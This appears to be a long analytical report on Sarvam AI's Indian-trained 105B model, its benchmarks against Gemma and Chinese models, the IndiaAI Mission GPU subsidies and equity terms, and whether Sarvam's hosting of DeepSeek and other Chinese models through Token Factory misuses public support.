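"Everything that Sarvam has built is from scratch, with no data dependency," Kumar said at the launch, according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026). The claim of no data dependency is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's account, which lists its own Nemotron datasets among the products Sarvam used. Sarvam trained on more than 4,096 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, in clusters run by the Indian cloud company Yotta. NVIDIA says in a separate engineering post that its engineers helped build the models and that Sarvam trained them with NVIDIA software.

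| Foreign ingredient | Could the supplier withhold it now? | Effect on Indian control |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's GPUs and networking | Yes, new ones | Large, because bigger models need more of them |
| Help from NVIDIA's engineers | Yes | Unclear, but possibly large |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets | Only future ones | Some, through what the model learned from them |
| NVIDIA's training software | Only future versions, as the code is open source | Small |
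| Published designs and methods from Chinese labs | No | None |

The published ideas include multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced. It compresses the numbers that a model stores about earlier tokens, so long documents take less memory. Sarvam's reinforcement learning also builds on methods that DeepSeek and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, described in papers. Nobody can take these ideas back now that Sarvam's engineers have understood and programmed them. Every lab builds on other labs' published work, and the Chinese labs all use the transformer, a design from Google.

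NVIDIA made several of its Nemotron datasets partly from text generated by other models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. A model trained in India could therefore have picked up some of DeepSeek's slant, as models distilled from R1 did. NVIDIA doesn't specify which datasets Sarvam used or for what, but Sarvam could settle the matter by publishing a list.

According to Sarvam's model card, operators should read the model's tool requests and reasoning with software written for GLM-4.5, from China's Z.ai. The shared software shows only that both models format their output the same way. GLM-4.5-Air is almost the same size as Sarvam 105B and also has 128 experts, but Sarvam can't simply have copied its weights, because GLM-4.5-Air has 46 layers to Sarvam's 32 and a different attention mechanism.

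The GPUs matter most for control, and Sarvam would have needed them however it built a model. NVIDIA's engineering help is harder to judge. NVIDIA describes in detail how the two companies made Sarvam 30B run faster, but devotes only one sentence to its help in building the models. It also has a commercial reason to take credit. If Sarvam can train its next model with less help, that will be better evidence of Indian ability than either company's account of the last one.

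### How Sarvam 105B compares in Indian languages

The most useful test is in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. NVIDIA has invested in Sarvam, and Kumar co-founded AI4Bharat, so any bias would more likely favor Sarvam. The researchers tested ten open-weight models in Indian languages, including Gemma 4 31B, which Token Factory also offers.

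| Test in Indian languages | Sarvam 105B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2026, four attempts) | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 72.5 | 84.4 |
| Engineering entrance exam, physics (JEE) | 66.6 | 90.9 |
| Questions from Indian exams (MILU 1.5) | 84.4 | 87.6 |
| Facts about India (IndicQuest) | 51.2 | 61.8 |
| Short programming tasks (HumanEval) | 97.2 | 99.7 |
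| Translation into Indian languages, marked by a judge | 81.5 | 58.7 |
| Usefulness in everyday chat (IndiVibe) | 83.0 | 77.6 |

Gemma did better on most of these, including the questions about India, so an Indian model does not necessarily know the country best. Sarvam 105B had a clear lead in one translation test, though Gemma was slightly ahead in others that measured overlap with a reference translation. Sarvam 105B also won on IndiVibe, a chat test that Sarvam designed. The win is still some evidence in its favour, because a Google model judged the answers and might be expected to favour Gemma's style. The same judge rated Gemma higher on two other sets of chat prompts.

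The comparison covered an earlier version of Sarvam 105B than the one on sale since November, and it left out Kimi, GLM and the DeepSeek models that Sarvam hosts. Developers' own results don't fill these gaps. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that Indian companies rarely report the same tests.

Training on Indian languages seems to make a model more consistent across them. In *IndicDBBench* (2026), which tests how well models turn questions into database queries, Sarvam 105B scored 7 percentage points lower in five Indian languages than in English. The drop was 18.6 points for Google's older Gemma 3 27B but only 6.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so a developer can get the same consistency without making India its priority.

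### Reasoning, coding and price

The gap in general ability is much larger. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) reported in April that Sarvam 105B scored 18 on the company's intelligence index. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported later that month that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is in Sarvam's catalogue, scored 52, apparently on the same version of the index.

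Sarvam 105B was weakest at coding. It completed 1.5% of a set of hard command-line tasks, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air, an older Chinese model of the same size. Its HumanEval score was near-perfect, but HumanEval consists of short exercises that most current models can do. Sarvam 105B also tended to guess when it lacked the facts. However, it beat GLM-4.5-Air on a group of agent tests, in which a model works through several steps with tools.

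Artificial Analysis has since moved to a harder index, and its page on Sarvam shows no score for the model on it. The table lists Artificial Analysis's newer scores for the hosted Chinese models, with prices from Sarvam AI's *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits*.

| Model | Active parameters | Index score, November 2026 | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 10.3 billion | No score | ₹10 / ₹25 |
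| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 33 | ₹14 / ₹55 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 20 | ₹18 / ₹230 |
| GLM 5.3 | 40 billion | 32 | ₹126 / ₹390 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 46 | ₹200 / ₹950 |

If the lender in Pune sends its 80,000-token loan file and gets back 2,000 tokens, it pays about ₹0.85 for Sarvam 105B, ₹1.23 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and ₹17.90 for Kimi. The Indian model is the cheapest, but the DeepSeek model costs only 38 paise more and can take images and inputs eight times as long. Sarvam sets both prices, and both are introductory, so the difference isn't good evidence of which model costs less to run.

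Sarvam updated the 105B weights on 22 November and now places the model in the "Flash-Lite" class, named after Google's range of small, cheap models. Kanchwala reports that in Sarvam's own tests, the update averages 73.9 on eight benchmarks for conversational agents, against 74.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. That is a respectable result for a model that answers customers' calls in Hindi, but it doesn't make Sarvam 105B a replacement for Kimi in a software team, and Sarvam doesn't market it as one.

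### What a team learns by training

If customers can get more from a foreign model, the case for training one in India depends on what the country gains besides the model itself.

Part of what an Indian-trained model adds is skill. Sarvam's engineers had to keep thousands of GPUs working together through training runs that lasted weeks, on clusters that NVIDIA calls unreliable in the early days. They also had to stop the router from sending most tokens to a few experts, which would leave the rest untrained. Hosting DeepSeek teaches engineers a lot about serving a model quickly but almost nothing about these problems. Kumar made this argument in July, saying "It is important that we have our own ability to build models" (*Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models*, 2026).

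When people leave, they take their skills with them. Sarvam said in July that it would open an American office to draw Indian-origin AI specialists back, according to 金融界's *印度Sarvam AI，宣布研发万亿级的T级AI大模型，预计半年内完成* (2026), a machine-written summary on a Chinese finance site. Working on a serious model is probably a better reason to return than maintaining someone else's, though salaries will matter too.

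A developer that trains from scratch also chooses the data and the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. The tokenizer directly affects cost. When NVIDIA and AI4Bharat translated English documents and counted the results with Gemma's tokenizer, 1,000 tokens of English became about 1,200 in Bengali, 2,900 in Odia and 7,600 in Manipuri. A Manipuri speaker using Gemma pays for all those tokens and waits for them. Sarvam designed its tokenizer for the 22 scheduled languages and says it is much more efficient for Odia and Manipuri. An operator can give a foreign model a new tokenizer, but then has to retrain the parameters that depend on the old one, and the model may get worse at other things.

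The freedom to choose training data is less useful when little text is available in Indian languages. FineWeb, a public collection of web text, has more than 14 trillion English words, while its multilingual companion has about 11 billion in Hindi. To address this shortage, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat produced 2.8 trillion tokens of Indian-language text by translating English documents, mostly with Gemma 4. Their experiments show that such text improves a model's knowledge and reasoning in Indian languages, but they note that translation can't supply facts missing from the English originals. A model trained in India on this material would write good Marathi, but much of its knowledge would still come from the English-language web.

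Finally, training its own model makes it easier for Sarvam to build the next version. It has the training data, the code, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), so it can return to an earlier stage and try something different. A company that downloads DeepSeek has only the finished weights. It can adapt them, but to remove a bad source from the pretraining data, it would have to train a new model from scratch on its own data.

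### The trillion-parameter model

In July, Sarvam announced a trillion-parameter model that is supposed to be about ten times bigger than its current one. It is meant for coding, cybersecurity and scientific research, and Kanchwala reported that it would cost customers a fifth of what global rivals charge. Sarvam's price list didn't include the model in early December, and Kumar's deadline is the end of January.

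A rough calculation shows whether the deadline is plausible. Pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token:

computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For Sarvam 105B that comes to about 7.4 × 10²³ operations. At 30% of their theoretical speed, 4,096 H100s can do this in about a week. Sarvam hasn't published the design of the larger model, but Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, can stand in for it. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training a model like this would take about four times as much computation, or four weeks on the same machines. Breakdowns and experiments would add considerable time, and post-training would take further months. Still, Sarvam appears to have had access to enough GPUs to train such a model by January.

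The new model might still not be good enough. A model equal to Kimi K2 would be 18 months behind Moonshot at release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has over three times as many active parameters. Sarvam has ten months of experience with the 105B model and can use everything Chinese labs have published since K2, so its new model may well be better than K2. But customers will compare it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Sarvam already sells.

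### Would fine-tuning be enough?

Much of what Indian users notice in a model, such as natural Hindi and sensible answers about ration cards, can come from fine-tuning. Sarvam-M is evidence for this. In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), it had the highest average of five older models on tests of Indian languages, safety and culture, scoring 74.4% compared with 72.1% for Gemma 2. It scored 60% on cultural knowledge, twice the next-best score. However, most of the scores are multiples of ten, which suggests that some tests had only a few questions.

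Singapore tried both approaches. AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained its first SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch in 2023, with three and seven billion parameters. It then switched to adapting American models, first Meta's Llama and later also Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, trained further on more than 100 billion tokens of text from the region. Alibaba had used about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, so AI Singapore added roughly 0.3%. The resulting model ranked first on AI Singapore's own leaderboard among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. It supports Tamil, so some Indians could use it.

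For most uses, Singapore's approach is better value. It also gives some protection against a cutoff, because a team that has worked with Llama, Gemma and Qwen can switch to whichever developer is still publishing. But the team always has to wait for another developer's next base model, and it inherits whatever is in the current one. Perplexity's repaired version of R1 began to censor again after compression, which shows that further training can suppress the old behaviour without removing it.

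India can reasonably want more than Singapore does, because it has about 1.4 billion people to share the cost of a model and a military that may need one whose training it can inspect. These are reasons to keep one or two teams able to train a large model from scratch, with enough GPUs to do it regularly, but they are weak reasons to make every Indian company do so. A startup that wants a legal assistant in Kannada would waste its money on pretraining, since fine-tuning either Gemma or Sarvam 105B would serve it well.

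### Where South Korea drew the line

A government that pays for models trained from scratch needs a way to tell which models qualify. South Korea faced this problem publicly after its science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 to compete to build a national model. The ministry supported their computing and planned a series of eliminations. By the new year, people were checking the teams' models for Chinese components.

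On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, the head of a Korean startup called Sionic AI, claimed that a contestant, Upstage, had derived its 100-billion-parameter model from GLM-4.5-Air. He had found that some parameters in the two models were almost identical. Upstage invited critics to a session the next day and showed them its training logs and checkpoints. Other researchers pointed out that parameters of that kind look alike even in unrelated models, and Ko apologised.

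Naver, the country's largest internet company, built a model that processed images using an encoder (the part that turns a picture into numbers) with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver responded that it had built the language model, the core of the system, itself. The ministry held that contestants had to train their own weights, and eliminated Naver on 15 January even though its overall score was among the top four. SK Telecom stayed in despite complaints that some of its code resembled DeepSeek's.

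The Korean rule therefore allows borrowed ideas and code but not borrowed weights. That makes sense if the aim is for teams to learn to build models. It has little to do with supply, since Alibaba couldn't have switched off an encoder that Naver had already downloaded. Sarvam-M would fail the same rule, and Sarvam 105B would pass if Sarvam's account of its training is accurate. Sarvam has promised to publish its training recipes, which would help other Indian teams. Training logs and checkpoints like those that cleared Upstage would be better proof, and MeitY could ask to see them before it describes another model as indigenous.

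## What public support obliged Sarvam to do

MeitY's right to demand training logs from Sarvam depends on what the company agreed to when it accepted government GPUs. That agreement isn't public, but the government published the terms on which startups could apply, and officials and reporters have disclosed enough figures to estimate what Sarvam received.

### The 2025 allocation

Private cloud companies own most of the GPUs offered through the IndiaAI Mission and rent them out by the hour. The mission pays part of the bill for users it approves. An allocation is therefore a period of discounted rental, and the recipient keeps no chips when it ends.

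In 2025 the mission approved 4,096 Nvidia H100s for Sarvam on Yotta's machines. According to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, the bill came to ₹246.71 crore and the subsidy to ₹98.68 crore. That is 40%:

98.68 ÷ 246.71 = 0.40

On these figures Sarvam had to find the other ₹148.03 crore itself.

The ₹246.71 crore bill is almost certainly the whole cost of the rental, before any subsidy. The blog veda.ng, citing Indian press reports, puts the rental period at six months. It also gives the lowest bid in the mission's tender for an H100 rented by the month, which was ₹134.10 an hour. At that rate, renting 4,096 of them for six months would cost about ₹241 crore, close to the amount billed.

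Sarvam was by far the largest recipient at the time. *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, a news report reposted on a phone maker's user forum, gives a total of 4,423 GPUs for the whole programme. Sarvam had 93% of them and 88% of the subsidy money. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, overtook it that September, when MeitY awarded the consortium ₹989 crore, according to Business Today's *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1500 cr boost* (2025). That is ten times Sarvam's subsidy, though it may pay for more than computing.

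### Later support

Krishnan said in November 2026 that the government was still supporting Sarvam's work on the trillion-parameter model, so the company has presumably received more support since 2025. Neither side has published the amount.

Official figures for GPU time don't fill the gap. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU hours by August (a lakh is 100,000). Sarvam's allocation of 4,096 GPUs would use about 179 lakh hours over six months, almost twice that total. The official count must therefore leave out most or all of Sarvam's allocation, and perhaps the other model builders' too.

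The government has also committed far more money than it has paid out. The agency that runs the mission had received only ₹400.94 crore by 9 February 2026, according to a parliamentary reply that veda.ng cites. That was 3.9% of the mission's five-year budget. If the agency had paid Sarvam's 2025 GPU subsidy in full by then, the subsidy took about a quarter of the money it had received.

### Was it 25%, 40% or 100%?

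The government and the press have given at least three figures for the share of computing costs that the mission covers.

| Date | Share | Who it was for |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Up to 40% | Approved users in general |
| 2025 | 40% | Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs |
| 2025 | 100% | Companies training foundation models |
| February 2026 | Up to 25% | Startups developing "sovereign" models |
| November 2026 | 40% | About 20 startups, including Sarvam |

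The January figure comes from MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). The news site Moneycontrol first reported the 100% figure, and Outlook Business and Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* repeated it. Moneycontrol's unnamed source said that the 40% rate was for other work, such as inference, and that people had wrongly thought it applied to training foundation models. But Sarvam was training a foundation model, and the allocation record shows 40%. The 25% figure comes from PIB, which described it as "a mix of grants and equity". The figure was 40% again when webindia123 carried Kumar's defence in November.

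Equity may explain some of the confusion. In June 2026 the Economic Times reported that Sarvam had issued compulsorily convertible debentures to the government in return for the subsidised computing. These are loans that must convert into shares, so Sarvam will repay the government in ownership instead of cash. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, which relays the report, puts the government's expected stake at 1 to 2% of a company valued at about $1.5 billion, or $15 million to $30 million.

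At roughly ₹90 to the dollar, the possible payments compare with that valuation as follows.

| If the debentures cover | Amount | In dollars | Share of $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40% subsidy | ₹98.68 crore | $11 million | 0.7% |
| The other 60% of the bill | ₹148.03 crore | $16 million | 1.1% |
| The whole bill | ₹246.71 crore | $27 million | 1.8% |

The subsidy alone is a little too small to account for the reported stake. The government may have paid the entire bill, giving 40% as a grant and taking debentures for the other 60%, which would make both the 40% and the 100% reports true. But veda.ng, summarising the same press coverage, links the debentures to the ₹98.68 crore. The stake could also be larger because debentures like these often convert at a discount to the latest valuation, or because Sarvam issued more of them for later GPUs. The 25% figure fits none of these explanations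 and may be a lower ceiling for startups that joined later.

The 40% figure is the safest because it is the only one given with Sarvam's name, a number of GPUs and an amount in rupees. If the government took debentures in exchange, "subsidy" is slightly misleading, since the public will get shares for the part of the bill it paid. Those shares would gain value if Token Factory made money.

Taking equity in Sarvam may also give the government a conflict of interest. Investors warned of such conflicts when MeitY earlier considered taking 2 to 4% of startups that received GPU grants, according to *MeitY may seek equity in exchange for subsidised GPU access*. When Krishnan cleared Sarvam in November, the government he spoke for already owned part of the company or expected to. A stake of 1 or 2% is unlikely to have influenced him much, but it's one more reason to want an outside auditor. Such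 a small stake also gives the government little say over what Sarvam sells, unless the contract adds special rights.

The mission will face this problem again. On 1 December it led a $27 million funding round in another Indian model builder, Soket AI, which released the weights of its 26-billion-parameter model EKA-1 at the same time (Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* (2026)).

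### What the call for proposals required

MeitY invited proposals for Indian foundation models on 30 January 2025 and had received 506 by the end of April. Janmabhumi, a Malayalam newspaper, reproduced the English text of the call, so the main terms can be compared with what Sarvam has done since.

| Subject | Terms for applicants | What Sarvam did |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Indian training data, clear milestones, a plan for upkeep | Released two models and is training a third |
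| Ownership | The builder keeps the intellectual property | Owns its models |
| Government use | A perpetual licence for public use | Published both models' weights, so anyone can use them |
| Open release | No requirement | Used the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Shares for the state | Possible later, by mutual consent | Issued convertible debentures |
| Exclusivity, or limits on other business | None | Hosts foreign models |

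The call doesn't prevent a startup from selling access to someone else's model. If anything, it encourages applicants to find something to sell. They had to submit financial projections and a "sustainability plan", and could also raise venture capital from investors, who would expect them to look for customers. The ministry had already asked applicants about revenue when Krishnan said in November that AI companies need a revenue model.

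The call didn't mention training from scratch either. It asked applicants to propose an architecture and a training method, but didn't specify whether they could start from another developer's weights. Raghavan's "rule number one" was therefore Sarvam's own rule. Critics can fairly hold the company to that promise, but quoting it doesn't show that Sarvam breached the mission's published terms.

Whether Sarvam had to release its model openly is less clear, because accounts from 2025 conflict. When the government chose Sarvam, Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4000 Nvidia GPUs* reported that the company wasn't expected to open-source its model. A month later the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced that Sarvam would develop "an open source 120 billion parameter" model. Sarvam eventually published the weights, but its model had 105 billion parameters. The difference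 matters little in practice, since a well-trained smaller model can easily beat a larger one, but it would matter if Sarvam's contract made 120 billion a milestone, because the mission pays companies in instalments as they reach milestones.

The government's licence could let it use Sarvam's trillion-parameter model even if Sarvam kept the weights private, provided the same terms apply to the newer support. The licence adds nothing for Sarvam 105B, which any ministry can download.

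The call for proposals promises selected applicants "formal funding or investment agreements", which could contain conditions that the call didn't mention. In August, veda.ng could not verify Sarvam's debenture contracts, among other documents. An exclusivity clause seems unlikely, because Krishnan's ministry presumably knows what it signed and he raised no objection. MeitY could remove the doubt by publishing the agreement with the prices blacked out.

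### Testing the charge of misuse

The simplest version of the charge is that publicly funded GPUs are running Chinese models. Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026) reports that Kumar denies it. Krishnan based his finding of no misuse on "what Sarvam has told us" and on users' experience. Users can't tell from a quick response who paid for the GPUs, so only Sarvam's own account is relevant to the charge.

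Indirect evidence also favours Sarvam. If the six-month period is right, the rental the mission approved in 2025 should have ended well before Token Factory opened. Sarvam had only rented those chips, so it couldn't have set them aside for DeepSeek. Any misuse would have to involve newer GPUs, most likely ones meant for the trillion-parameter model.

Sarvam could also afford to do what Kumar says it did. A model does about two arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 16 billion active parameters, and Sarvam reports 450 billion tokens a day:

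2 × 16 billion × 450 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10²² operations a day

An H100 running at 30% of its theoretical speed does about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the load needs roughly 560 of them. Busy hours and the slowness of generating text would raise that number, while the cache would lower it. Even a thousand, at perhaps $40,000 each with servers and networking, would cost about $40 million. Sarvam raised $346 million in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026). It may also have rented the chips, since Kumar's word, "procured", could cover renting.

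By the same estimate, if Sarvam still has a training cluster of about 4,096 subsidised GPUs, it could run the whole DeepSeek load on one in seven of them. Somebody should check whether it has done so. Large training runs lose time to breakdowns, so an official looking only at how fast the new model was progressing might miss a diversion of that size. There is no evidence of a diversion, and with a January deadline Sarvam has good reason to use every training GPU for training.

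An auditor could settle the matter with ordinary records. Sarvam should have purchase or rental contracts for Token Factory's GPUs that list the machines' serial numbers or addresses. Whichever cloud company supplies the subsidised cluster will have logs of its network traffic. A cluster used for hosting receives a constant stream of small requests from thousands of customers, while one used for training mostly exchanges data internally, so the two would be easy to tell apart.

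Inference on subsidised GPUs might not even break the mission's general rules. Outlook Business reports that the 40% rate expressly covers inference. A consultant told Business Standard in July that more than 60% of the startups asking for access wanted GPUs for inference, although training still used about 80% of the hours. These descriptions refer to the kind of work, not to where a model comes from. A startup might therefore be able to run DeepSeek at public expense without breaking any rule. Sarvam would still have been wrong to use GPUs it had obtained for training, but it could perhaps have applied for others.

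### Does subsidised training free money for hosting?

Using separate chips for hosting doesn't answer the subtler objection that money is interchangeable. Suppose a startup has ₹250 crore and plans to spend all of it on training a model. If the state pays ₹100 crore of the bill, the startup can spend the ₹100 crore it saves on GPUs to host DeepSeek. The hosting service then exists because of the subsidy, even though no subsidised chip runs a Chinese model. Bordoloi's concession to the critics comes close to this argument.

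Whether the subsidy freed money for other uses depends on what Sarvam would have done without it. If Sarvam would have trained the 105B model anyway, the subsidy freed ₹98.68 crore. If not, it freed no money, and Sarvam may have put ₹148 crore of private money into an Indian model that wouldn't otherwise exist.

Raghavan said in February that Sarvam couldn't have trained such models without the mission's grant. The company's finances in 2025 support his claim, though he had reason to credit a sponsor anyway. Sarvam's largest funding round by then had raised $41 million, in December 2023, and the full GPU bill would have used about two-thirds of that. It also had salaries to pay and other products to run. A private investor might have covered the gap, but an Indian startup with no large model of its own would have had trouble finding such an investor.

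The objection is stronger against the support Sarvam receives now. A company that has raised $346 million in a year can pay for much of its own training, and it has commercial reasons to want a trillion-parameter model with or without government help. More of today's subsidy therefore probably replaces money Sarvam would have spent anyway. The amount is still fairly small, since another subsidy of ₹98.68 crore would equal about 3% of what the company raised in 2026. Token Factory hardly depends on it.

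Almost any subsidy is open to this objection. A farmer who buys subsidised fertiliser can spend the savings on a motorbike, and few people would call that a misuse of the subsidy. A government can't easily control how recipients spend the money they save, but it can decide what to ask for in return. In Sarvam's case it asked for a model, a licence and, later, shares. The public spent about 70 paise per Indian and got a 105-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, as well as a claim on part of the company. Even a critic of Token Factory could consider that a reasonable bargain.

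Sarvam's allocation probably didn't deprive other startups of much computing either. veda.ng cites an Economic Times report that providers had committed 33,099 GPUs to the pool, the mission had assigned 12,638, and users were running only 7,418. With so many GPUs idle, a startup that couldn't get any was more likely held up by paperwork or its share of the bill than by Sarvam.

### Why people expected more

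As far as outsiders can tell, Sarvam was legally required only to build a model and let the government use it. The public had reason to expect more, because the Press Information Bureau announced that the company would build "India's Sovereign LLM Ecosystem" (LLM means large language model). An ecosystem is much bigger than a model, and the word "sovereign" gave people reason to judge everything Sarvam did afterwards by the standard of sovereignty.

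The government then kept presenting Sarvam as a success, and its statements raised more hopes than talk of discounted GPU rental alone would have. Vaishnaw, the IT minister, had said in early 2025 that India could produce a "world-class" model within nine or ten months, according to Indian Startup News' *Indian govt receives 67 proposals for domestic AI foundational models*. Sarvam announced its two models ten months after the government selected it. In July 2026 Vaishnaw told Parliament that the models were among the notable results of the programme, which ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes as support for "indigenous sovereign" models.

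Sarvam encouraged the same hopes and seems to have benefited from them. Its $346 million was 87% of the money raised by Indian-language AI startups in 2026, and Business Standard links the concentration of funding in a few firms to growing concern about AI sovereignty. If a company raises money partly by promising national independence, people who believed the promise are entitled to ask about a catalogue of mostly Chinese models, regardless of what its contract allows.

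They can fairly demand less than many of them seem to think. By Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's standard, Sarvam has to answer for the Indian models it was expected to develop. It would fail that standard if it stopped building good ones, whether or not it also hosted DeepSeek. The company also owed the public a clear account of its plans. It could have given one on 17 November, when Raghavan was in Bengaluru warning about rented AI, by explaining why it was about to rent out foreign models itself.

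### DeepSeek in India before Token Factory

The Indian government was recommending this kind of hosting almost two years earlier. On 30 January 2025, the day MeitY opened its call for Indian models, Vaishnaw told reporters that India would soon host DeepSeek on Indian servers, which he presented as an answer to privacy worries. The day before, the finance ministry had told its staff to keep ChatGPT and DeepSeek off office computers because they might expose government documents. Together, the announcements amounted to a policy of using Chinese models safely for now while paying Indian companies to build replacements, which is nearly the same as Sarvam's defence of Token Factory.

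Krutrim put DeepSeek on its own cloud at about the same time, and Yotta launched its "sovereign" chatbot soon afterwards. Both drew criticism, but the best-documented complaint, from the China Media Project, was about the models' answers. Neither company seems to have faced a backlash like Sarvam's simply for hosting a Chinese model. E2E Networks, an Indian cloud company that rents out GPUs and offers open-weight models, has also largely avoided one.

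Public money only partly explains the difference. Krutrim wasn't among the first twelve model builders the mission selected, so critics had no training subsidy to complain about. Yotta, however, has received a lot of public money indirectly, including for Sarvam's H100s, and it went further than Sarvam by calling a chatbot that ran DeepSeek "sovereign". But the mission pays Yotta to rent out machines, and nobody had asked it to build India's model. People seem to object to Sarvam's hosting because the government gave Sarvam that job.

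Timing probably mattered too. In January 2025 India had no large model of its own, so hosting DeepSeek R1 didn't mean neglecting one. R1 had just surprised the industry by matching American models at low cost, and hosting it looked like a quick way to catch up. By November 2026 the government had been telling Indians for almost two years that their own models were coming, and Sarvam, the first company it had picked, was advertising Kimi.

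The government, which advocates hosting open-weight models, has since started using them too, though Krishnan didn't say whose models it runs. If some are Chinese, the ministry could hardly object to Sarvam selling a bank access to Chinese models. If officials have avoided Chinese models for their own work, they should explain why, because Token Factory's customers would want to know.

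## Does selling foreign models pay for Indian ones or replace them?

Kumar and Krishnan both defend Token Factory partly by arguing that Sarvam needs revenue. The company has published one volume figure and a full price list, which allow a rough estimate of the money involved.

### What 450 billion tokens a day might earn

A host's daily revenue is simple to calculate:

revenue = tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × price per million tokens

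Business Standard reports 450 billion tokens a day for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. At an illustrative price of $0.20 per million tokens, that would bring in $90,000 a day, or about $33 million a year.

Sarvam AI charges ₹14 per million fresh input tokens, ₹0.25 per million cached input tokens and ₹55 per million output tokens. The company would earn ₹230 crore a year if all 450 billion tokens were fresh input, but ₹4 crore if they were all cached input.

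AI agents use the cache heavily because they usually resend the whole conversation at every step. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens at each of 20 steps sends 420,000 tokens in total, but only 40,000 are new. The other 90% can come from the cache. Sarvam AI's page for the DeepSeek model lists long documents and "agentic workflows" as recommended uses, so cached tokens could easily make up most of the volume.

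Sarvam hasn't published its serving costs, but they can be estimated. The load would need about 560 H100s if every token required the same amount of work. The cost estimate instead assumes that an output token takes five times as much GPU time as a fresh input token and that a cached token takes none. It also assumes that Sarvam needs twice its average capacity to handle busy hours and that an H100 costs ₹134.10 an hour, the lowest bid in the IndiaAI Mission's tender.

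| Cached / fresh input / output | Revenue a year | GPU cost a year | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 90% / 10% (documents read once) | ₹297 crore | ₹184 crore | ₹113 crore |
| 50% / 40% / 10% (mixed use) | ₹184 crore | ₹118 crore | ₹66 crore |
| 90% / 8% / 2% (mostly agents) | ₹40 crore | ₹24 crore | ₹16 crore |

The first row works out to about $0.20 per million tokens, so the illustrative price is reasonable only if customers hardly use the cache. The surplus in the last column still has to cover salaries, sales and tax. It would shrink by at least half if an H100 cost $2 an hour instead of about $1.50, and grow with newer chips that serve more tokens for the same money.

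### What the volume figure may include

Sarvam hasn't said whether the 450 billion tokens include cached ones. The total could also include Sarvam's own use of DeepSeek, for example to generate training data, and customer requests that were discounted or covered by free credits. Some customers may be abroad, since Sarvam publishes guides for developers moving from American hosts such as Together AI.

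A small number of heavy users could account for all 450 billion tokens. Sarvam's ₹49,999-a-month Growth plan allows 1,000 requests a minute to the DeepSeek model. An account that sent 10,000-token requests at that rate all day would use 14.4 billion tokens, so about 31 such accounts would reach the total. The figure is therefore weak evidence that Indian businesses have widely adopted the service.

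Even the whole Indian market would be fairly small at these prices. Kumar estimates it at a "few trillion" tokens a day, webindia123 reports. If Sarvam served three trillion a day, the low end of that estimate, at $0.20 per million, it would take in only about $219 million a year before costs. The companies that now sell imported tokens to India presumably earn much more, because many of those tokens come from expensive frontier models.

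### Could this pay for a large model?

The GPUs for Sarvam's first two large models cost about ₹247 crore, including the part the government subsidised. On the estimates above, a year's profit from hosting DeepSeek, before staff costs, would cover between 7% and 46% of a bill that size. The planned trillion-parameter model will need more computing.

Investors are therefore paying for most of Sarvam's model-building, and token sales are at best a supplement. Dhruvaraj reports that Sarvam's latest funding round raised about $309 million, roughly 25 times the largest surplus in the table. The company also has a $1.5 billion data-centre partnership with HCLTech in the state of Odisha and wants to expand from about 2,000 to 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

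Token sales may help more by persuading investors to keep funding Sarvam. Dhruvaraj reports that the company's revenue grew from ₹1.5 crore to ₹45.1 crore (about $5 million) in the year to March 2026. Investors have valued it at roughly 300 times that revenue. Even the agent-heavy mix would nearly double revenue, and Sarvam has good reason to show such growth because it needs to raise money again.

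Falling prices make hosting a less reliable source of income. Sarvam AI earlier listed DeepSeek V4 Flash, the previous version, at ₹19.8 for input, ₹0.63 for cached input and ₹59.4 for output. Customers now pay about a quarter less for the same work and get a better model. The price of Sarvam's own 105B model has fallen faster. It was $0.80 per million tokens in July, and *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026) reports that Sarvam cut it from $0.44 to $0.15 in November.

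### How much do people use Sarvam's own models?

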